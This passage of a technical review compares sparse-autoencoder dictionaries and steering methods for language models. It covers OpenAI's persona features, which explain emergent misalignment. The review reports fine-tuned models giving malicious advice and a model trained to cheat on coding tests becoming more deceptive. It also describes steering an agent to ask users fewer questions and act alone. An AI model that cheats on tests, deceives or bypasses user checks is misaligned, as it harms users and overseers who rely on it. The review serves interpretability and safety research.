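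The second SAE row in the table shows how large that part may be. For this row, Wu and colleagues ignored the latents' labels and picked whichever latent best separated the training examples. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closes about 90% of the gap to the best method. But this selection uses the same labelled examples as the supervised methods, and its score is barely higher than that of counting words.

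Choosing latents this way slightly lowered the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. Either the dictionary has few latents that steer well, or this method misses them because it selects latents by what makes them fire and not by what their directions do to the output. Munigety's results on the IOI task, where these two criteria often disagreed, make the second explanation plausible. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) defend it in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. A fairer test could take the 20 latents that best detect a concept, try steering with each, and keep the one that steers best. The five instructions that AxBench already uses to choose the steering strength would be enough for this.

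Two other explanations for the low steering scores seem weaker. One is that the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries came from the base model instead of the instruction-tuned one, but the SAE latents also scored poorly on the 9B model. The other is that steering was done by adding a latent's direction, whereas Anthropic usually fixes the latent at a set value, but that method scored lower on average, at 0.088.

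### Generating directions from descriptions

ReFT-r1 needs new examples and a new training run for every concept. Wu and colleagues tried to avoid both by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B to predict a concept's ReFT-r1 vector from its description. For concepts not seen during fine-tuning, the predicted vectors detected the concept almost as well as those ReFT-r1 learned, but they steered worse, scoring 0.415 against 0.509 on the 2B model and 0.466 against 0.630 on the 9B model.

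*HYPERSTEER* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) improved on this with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs parameters for another network. The hypernetwork is a copy of the Gemma model with the last layers removed, and it turns a concept's description into a steering vector. Training reduces the steered model's prediction error on AxBench's roughly 16,000 concepts. One version takes only the description as input, while the best version also takes the steered model's activations on the user's prompt. The table compares steering scores at layer 20, where "new" concepts are ones the hypernetwork never trained on.

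| Method | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and prompt | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The best version steers better than ReFT-r1, even towards new concepts. It matches prompting on concepts it trained on but does worse than prompting on new ones. It produces a different vector for every prompt, so it doesn't give one direction per concept to collect in a dictionary. The description-only version does give a fixed direction for each concept. On the 9B model, it steers about as well towards new concepts as ReFT-r1 does towards concepts it trained on, though the two scores come from different sets of 500 concepts. Sun and colleagues tested only steering,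 so it's unclear whether these vectors would also work as detectors.

HyperSteer depends even more on Gemma Scope's labels, because it learns from the whole list of concept names. Its score on new concepts rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training concepts. Sun and colleagues list label quality as a limitation of their method and suggest collecting concepts from people instead.

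In *METASTEER*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) replace the separate directions with one small set of changes to the model's attention weights, again trained on AxBench's concept data and used for every concept. They report beating prompting on AxBench with all six models they tried, including by 1.51 to 1.05 on Gemma 2 2B. Wu and colleagues' prompting baseline scored about 0.7 on that model, so scores from the two papers can't be ranked together. Since the weight changes are the same for every concept, the input has to determine which concept the model produces. This is closer to training a model to follow steering requests than to building a dictionary.

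### Concepts with many values

Refusal is either present or absent, but a concept such as "animals" covers many different things, including lions, newts and bees. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested in *MAXBENCH* whether one direction is enough for such broad concepts. They chose the six concepts themselves (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years), so the list doesn't depend on any dictionary's labels.

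They compared single directions with affine subspaces, which are sets of points of the form

$$\mathbf{b} + q_1\mathbf{l}_1 + \dots + q_k\mathbf{l}_k$$

Here $\mathbf{b}$ is the average activation on examples of the concept, the $\mathbf{l}_i$ are directions along which those activations vary, and the $q_i$ can take any value. For each method, they drew 30 random points per prompt and mixed each point into the model's activations. They scored the steered replies on AxBench's three ratings plus a fourth for how many different animals or countries the replies mention.

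| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 1.02 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Difference in means, one direction | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Difference in means, affine subspace | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

The order of the first three rows is nearly the reverse of the order in AxBench. ReFT-r1 is last of the three methods on all four models, and SAE latents beat a single difference-in-means direction on three of the models. The diversity rating isn't the reason for the reversal, because ReFT-r1 is also last of the three on AxBench's original ratings.

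Appapogu and colleagues' steering method probably accounts for much of the reversal. ReFT-r1 learns a vector to add, but they replaced part of each activation with the sampled point because adding made the replies repetitive. Their description also implies that the random multiples of a single direction centre on zero. If so, about half the points would lie on the opposite side from the concept, which would hurt any method with only one direction. The SAE results also had the advantage of using up to 16 latents per concept and the better of two sampling methods. The results are good evidence that ReFT-r1 vectors don't transfer to a different way of steering, but weaker evidence that SAE latents are better directions.

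The advantage of affine subspaces looks better supported, and most of it comes from the offset $\mathbf{b}$. On Gemma 3 1B, sampling around the average with no learned directions scored 1.39 and beat every method that uses a single direction. On the other models, the same method scored 0.63 or less, so the directions matter there too. A dictionary with one direction per concept may therefore suit a concept like "refusal" better than one like "animals".

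Appapogu and colleagues also counted the animals, countries, plants and vehicles that appeared in the steered replies but not in their labelled examples. On Gemma 3 27B, steering with SAE latents produced 46 to 57 of these per concept, more than any other method, while ReFT-r1 produced at most 9. Training on broad text seems to have helped the latents cover members of each concept that the examples lacked. On the smaller models, though, other methods mostly produced more.

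### Proposing names and sharpening them

Wu and colleagues suggest that supervised and unsupervised dictionaries complement each other. Supervised training requires a list of concepts in advance, and an unsupervised dictionary can supply it. AxBench already gets its concepts this way. A language model describes an SAE latent, another writes examples from the description, and supervised training on those examples produces a new direction.

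The second half of this process uses only the descriptions from the first half, which limits what it can fix. If the SAE lacks a latent for a concept, the concept will be missing from the list. For example, a list drawn from the web-text dictionary for Qwen would probably have left out refusal, though anyone who thought of it could add it. The list also copies the SAE's feature splitting. Wu and colleagues' dictionary has separate entries for error messages about system calls and file operations, for errors in server or network operations, and for warnings about file access.

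A description can also replace an unfamiliar pattern with a familiar one. If a labelling model had described Makelov and colleagues' latent for names beginning with E as "personal names", supervised training would have produced a good direction for personal names and lost the original pattern. Comparing each trained direction with the latent its name came from could catch some of these cases, because a large difference would suggest a wrong label or a latent with no simple description.

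Supervised training also can't confirm that the model already had the proposed concept. ReFT-r1 is trained to find any vector that makes the model write about the concept, and such a vector could exist even if the model doesn't normally use it. Evidence that the model has the concept has to come from interventions on the original latent.

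## What the dictionaries showed that nobody was looking for

Supervised training can only produce directions for concepts that somebody has already named. Two studies with surprising results suggest what it can miss, using dictionaries that people had shaped to different degrees. Researchers at OpenAI used a general dictionary to explain a behaviour they didn't understand. An independent researcher trained dictionaries on chat and tool-use data, tried to control five named traits with them, and concluded that the five were largely a single trait.

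### Bad advice and a villain's voice

Betley and colleagues had found that OpenAI's model GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect isn't limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, such as health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any domain made the model misbehave broadly. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

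Nothing in the words "car maintenance" or "bad advice" explains the bank robbery, so the researchers had no obvious concept to look for. They guessed that whatever connects the two had formed during pretraining, and trained their dictionary there. It had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token, and learned from 136 billion tokens of pretraining text run through the base model. They then applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. For each latent, they computed how much its average strength had risen on 44 test questions designed to elicit misaligned answers:

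$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{fine-tuned}})] - \mathbb{E}[f_i(\mathbf{x}_{\text{original}})]$$

The search then narrowed in steps:

1. Average $\Delta_i$ over nine misaligned models, rank all the latents, and keep the top 1,000.
2. Add each of these directions to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misalignment.
3. For each of the 40, find the greatest strength that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten latents that cause the most misalignment at that strength.
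4. Subtract the ten directions from the misaligned models and check whether their answers improve.

Latent number 10 in the ranking had the strongest effect. In general text, it fires most on quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime airmen joking about their targets. Adding its direction to GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The paper calls it the "toxic persona" latent, and OpenAI's public summary calls it the "misaligned persona". Several of the other nine fire on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and sarcastic characters in fiction.

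This suggested an explanation. To predict its pretraining text, the model learns to write as many kinds of character, including villains and jokers. Such characters are more likely than a helpful assistant to give bad advice, so making them more active lowers the fine-tuning loss, but the model also takes on their other behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested one step of this explanation by adding the toxic persona direction to the original model, without fine-tuning it, and measuring how well it predicted the training answers. Its prediction error fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice.

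The latent's activation also rose in cases that the 44 questions missed. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers began to appear when 25% of the training answers were wrong for health advice and 75% for code. Activation also rose in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored zero on the same questions but was more deceptive in other evaluations. The latent was not very active in models fine-tuned on wrong answers written by people. Those models occasionally gave malicious replies along with many incoherent ones, and the malicious replies probably have a different cause.

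### How much of this was a discovery?

The researchers already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and kept the latents that reproduced it, so finding a latent for toxic speech is not very surprising. The sarcasm latents are more surprising, as is the explanation that links both kinds of latent to characters in the pretraining text. That explanation is an unexpected finding by the definition used here, since neither the broad corpus nor the word "misalignment" specified it in advance.

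Soligo and colleagues found a direction that controls the misaligned behaviour without a dictionary, by taking the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. The dictionary also split the behaviour into parts that people could interpret. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors, while steering with a satire latent did. Models trained on obviously wrong advice tended to activate the sarcasm latents, and models trained on subtly wrong advice activated a latent for understatement. Some evidence was visible without a dictionary, because reasoning models that OpenAI had rewarded for wrong answers sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or another alternative character.

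Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ranking depended on the 44 questions. They ranked the latents again using only 100 random examples from each model's fine-tuning data, which an auditor would have even without suspecting any particular behaviour.

| Latent | Rank on the test questions | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
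| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Below 1,000 |

Someone who read the top 100 of 2.1 million latents would therefore have seen the four most important ones. They might not have recognised them as a warning, and the later steering steps still require a test for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues call this a relatively easy audit, because the misalignment was prominent, simple to grade and caused by a short, narrow fine-tuning run. They mention a harder one, a red-teaming exercise by Marks and colleagues in which some teams used SAEs to find a problem they had not been told about and trace it to the training data.

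The finding doesn't seem to be limited to one dictionary. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes work on Llama and Qwen models that began without knowledge of OpenAI's results. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that in four further models, misaligned fine-tuning amplified latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Between 7% and 27% of the latents changed at all, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change.

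### Would a chat-only or labelled dictionary have held it?

A dictionary trained only on conversations would probably have had a latent close to the toxic persona latent. When Wang and colleagues ran LmSys conversations through the chat model, that latent fired most on jailbreaks and on passages that users had flagged as offensive. In a test on jailbreak prompts collected online, its peak activation separated jailbreaks that assign the model a character from ordinary, harmless instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with 0.93. The Qwen researchers trained their chat-data dictionary on the same LmSys collection, so the concept occurs in text normally used to train such dictionaries.

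Someone who looked only at conversations would probably have called this a jailbreak latent instead. That name would usefully suggest that bad advice makes the model behave as if a user had jailbroken it, but it would leave out the villains in ordinary text, which the explanation depends on. Running general text through a chat-trained dictionary could reveal them, if someone thought to try it. Latents for conflict in fiction or first-person stories seem less likely to appear in a chat-only dictionary at all.

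The general dictionary's size also helped. It had 64 times as many latents and 340 times as many training tokens as the Qwen researchers' web-text dictionary, which lacked a good refusal latent. Many of the ten latents respond to the tone of a long passage rather than to particular words, so they can fire on many tokens in each document. By the firing-rate argument, this makes them easier to learn from broad text than a concept confined to one word. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives some support for using pretraining text. It reports that directions for four personas, taken from a base model's checkpoint, still steer the fully trained chat versions, although it covers only two model families.

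A labelled dictionary would have needed the right label to find the persona. Labelling the persona is easy now that it is known, but before the study a natural choice was "misaligned answer". Training on that label would probably have given a direction like the one Soligo and colleagues calculated. That direction could have detected and suppressed the behaviour without separating toxicity from satire and understatement or revealing the link to fictional characters.

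### Five traits and one axis

In March 2026, Yap reported a different kind of surprise in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. The paper studied Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. Yap trained nine dictionaries at different layers, each with 8,192 or 16,384 latents, on 200 million tokens of chat logs and synthetic tool-use conversations. The training used no labels, but the choice of text had already tilted the dictionaries towards the behaviour of assistants.

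The labels came in afterwards, for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, willingness to take risks, and deference. Yap generated 1,520 pairs of prompts, one meant to bring out a trait and the other to suppress it. For each trait, he trained a linear probe on the latents and turned its weights $w_i$ into a steering vector:

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

He added multiples of these vectors to the model's activations while it worked through 50 scenarios as an agent. The model could run code, search the web, read or write files, or ask the user a question. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were questions to the user. When he added twice the autonomy vector, questions fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10.

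Yap got surprising results when scoring every vector on every trait. The table shows the difference from the unsteered model in standard deviations, with each vector added at twice its length. Labels in quotation marks are the traits the scores represent.

| Vector trained for | Asks no questions ("autonomy") | Other tool calls ("tool use") | Turns taken ("persistence") | Share of calls that run code or write files ("risk") |
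|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector made the model ask fewer questions, even the one for deference. No vector affected its own trait more than all the others. Yap concluded that the five traits mostly reflect a single agency axis, the disposition to act independently or defer to the user. The vectors are almost perpendicular, with a largest cosine similarity of 0.086, so this axis is a pattern in the model's behaviour and not one direction in its activations. Most come from different layers, which makes their similarities hard to interpret, but the vectors for tool use and risk share a layer and are also nearly perpendicular.

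### What the agency scores measure

The scores may make the traits look more alike than they are. A scenario counts as autonomous if the model asks no questions and as deferential if it asks at least one, so the deference score, which the table omits, is always the opposite of the autonomy score. A model that does nothing also counts as autonomous. The published effects fit a baseline in which the unsteered model asked no questions in 27 of the 50 scenarios. On that baseline, the highest possible score is 1.29, which requires the steered model to ask no questions in all 50. Yap classes the two vectors with this score as failures because they suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions. In the best setting he reports for the risk vector, 70% of scenarios ended without any tool call, compared with 38% for the unsteered model.

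Yap acknowledges the overlap between autonomy and deference and relies on the tool-use and risk scores, which he counts separately. But only three of the five vectors raised tool use by a statistically significant amount. The risk score is a share of all tool calls, including questions, so removing the questions raises it as long as any code call remains.

The result for deference may come from how it was defined. Yap describes a deferential model as one that follows instructions literally, avoids challenging the user and holds back suggestions. There's no reason to expect such a model to ask more questions, and it might well ask fewer. The score seems to measure something other than what the label describes, in which case the vector could have worked as intended and still looked like a failure.

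The size of the changes is another problem. Scaled to three times its length, the tool-use vector was 12.8 times as large as a typical activation. A change that large might stop the model from asking questions whatever its direction, and none of the 35 steered conditions used a random direction as a control. However, the vectors had different effects on what the model did instead. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, while with the strongest tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. Some general tendency to act or ask seems plausible, but the evidence for one dominant axis is much weaker than the table suggests.

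This surprise came from the steering test, and the dictionaries made little visible contribution to the result. They supplied the latents for the probes, but Yap didn't compare his vectors with difference-in-means directions, which need no dictionary. The dictionaries might still contain something about agency. Just 48 of the 16,384 latents account for half the squared length of the autonomy vector, but Yap didn't check which text activates them. If one of them fires when an assistant is choosing between asking and acting, that would be much better evidence for the axis than the scores are.

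### Two views of what a dictionary is for

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, meaning that the researcher can't say in advance which concept answers the question, even if it turns out to be a familiar one. OpenAI's result fits this well, since a villain is a familiar concept. Peng and colleagues expect SAEs to have less of an advantage on tasks like Yap's plan, which fixes five traits from the start. They contrast SAEs with concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of human-chosen concepts and base their answer only on those.

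O'Neill and colleagues argue that broad dictionaries miss the concepts that matter in a field. This is largely compatible with using dictionaries to find concepts nobody was looking for, because choosing medical text narrows the subject without naming any particular concept. Peng and colleagues' examples include dictionaries trained on narrow collections of news headlines and speeches in the US Congress. The latents for speeches include one for postal reform and one for criticism of Congress for doing nothing, and the aim was to find out which latents predict the speaker's party. They also cite Movva and colleagues, who used SAEs on the human judgments that developers use to train chat models and found that people often preferred toxic replies.

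A narrow corpus works for discovery when the researcher knows which text the answer will appear in, as with a question about headlines. Emergent misalignment was harder to study this way, because the training data was about cars or code, the bad behaviour appeared in answers about money and power, and the explanation involved characters from stories and interviews. No one would have chosen that mixture as a domain beforehand. This favours a broad dictionary for explaining unexpected behaviour, if it is big enough to include the relevant concepts.

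### When a missing concept distorts the named ones

A concept missing from a fixed list can make the listed ones contradict each other. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Concept frustration* with someone who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by the distance to each pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means moving away from the other. Travelling down towards the Earth's centre brings the person closer to both, which makes no sense until depth is added to the list.

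They turn this into a test that compares two named concepts with a latent $j$ from a dictionary trained without labels. Let $Z_{12}$ be the similarity between the directions of the two named concepts, and $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ their similarities to the latent. The three are frustrated if

$$\text{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j})$$

For example, if the two named concepts have a similarity of −0.6, they are opposed. But if each also has a similarity of −0.5 to the latent, the product of those two similarities is +0.25, which suggests that the concepts should go together. The size of that product measures the conflict. Parisini and colleagues weight all the similarities towards directions that affect a classifier's decision on the task, because ordinary cosine similarity failed to detect the conflict in their experiments.

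A concept bottleneck model was tested on 600 artificial datasets with known concepts, only some of which were named for it to use. The model was less accurate when the hidden concepts conflicted with the named ones than when they reinforced them. A classifier without a bottleneck did about equally well in both cases, so the conflict had not made the task harder. When the concepts conflicted, the bottleneck model also estimated the named concepts less accurately, and the correlations between its estimates were further from the true ones.

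The evidence from real data is weaker. One experiment used positive and negative sentiment to recognise sarcastic headlines. These two concepts are opposed, but both correlate with a third, the intensity of the sentiment. Adding intensity to the list of concepts reduced the conflict between the first two. Adding a wing pattern had a similar effect in a task that distinguishes gulls from terns in photographs. In both tasks the p-value was 0.0488, barely below the usual threshold, and it came from ten training runs whose data largely overlapped. Parisini and colleagues also chose the third concept because they knew it would conflict. They have shown that leaving out a known concept produces detectable conflict, but not yet that people can use such conflict to find an unknown concept. Their dictionary for the headlines had only 300 latents, so the method also needs testing on language model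 dictionaries of normal size.

### How a surprise gets lost

A dictionary trained on narrower text may have no latent for a concept, and the gap is hard to notice. If OpenAI had trained its dictionary only on the misaligned model's activations on bad advice about cars, the toxic persona would have been active, as the ranking on fine-tuning data shows, but perhaps on nearly every passage. A direction that is always present at about the same strength needs no latent, because the dictionary's constant offset can represent it. Even if the persona did get a latent, its strongest examples would all be about cars, and a reader would have little reason to think of villains. A dictionary trained on a broad corpus can also miss a concept, as happened with refusal in the Qwen experiment, and only a comparison with a dictionary trained on other text would reveal the omission.

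Labels hide an unexpected concept in a different way, by leading people to mistake it for one they already had a word for. The concept is still in the model, and may even be in the dictionary. A single "misaligned" label would have hidden satire and understatement this way. Yap's deference trait may be another case, if the vector captured literal obedience and the score measured questions. Free latents offer some protection, since they can represent what the labels leave out. But a frustrating concept is related to both of the named concepts it sets against each other, so AlignSAE's decorrelation term would tend to penalise a free latent for representing it.

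A concept can also have a good latent that nobody has interpreted. Yap never interpreted the latents behind his vectors, and AlignSAE left its free latents uninterpreted too. OpenAI had 2.1 million latents and needed a ranking to choose which to interpret. Its first study ranked them by how much their activation had risen. Overlooked latents are the easiest kind of loss to repair, because finding them requires no new training. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the other end of the same ranking, the latents whose activation had fallen most after training on bad advice. Several of them relate to explaining things and giving advice, and strengthening them in a misaligned model brought its behaviour back towards normal.
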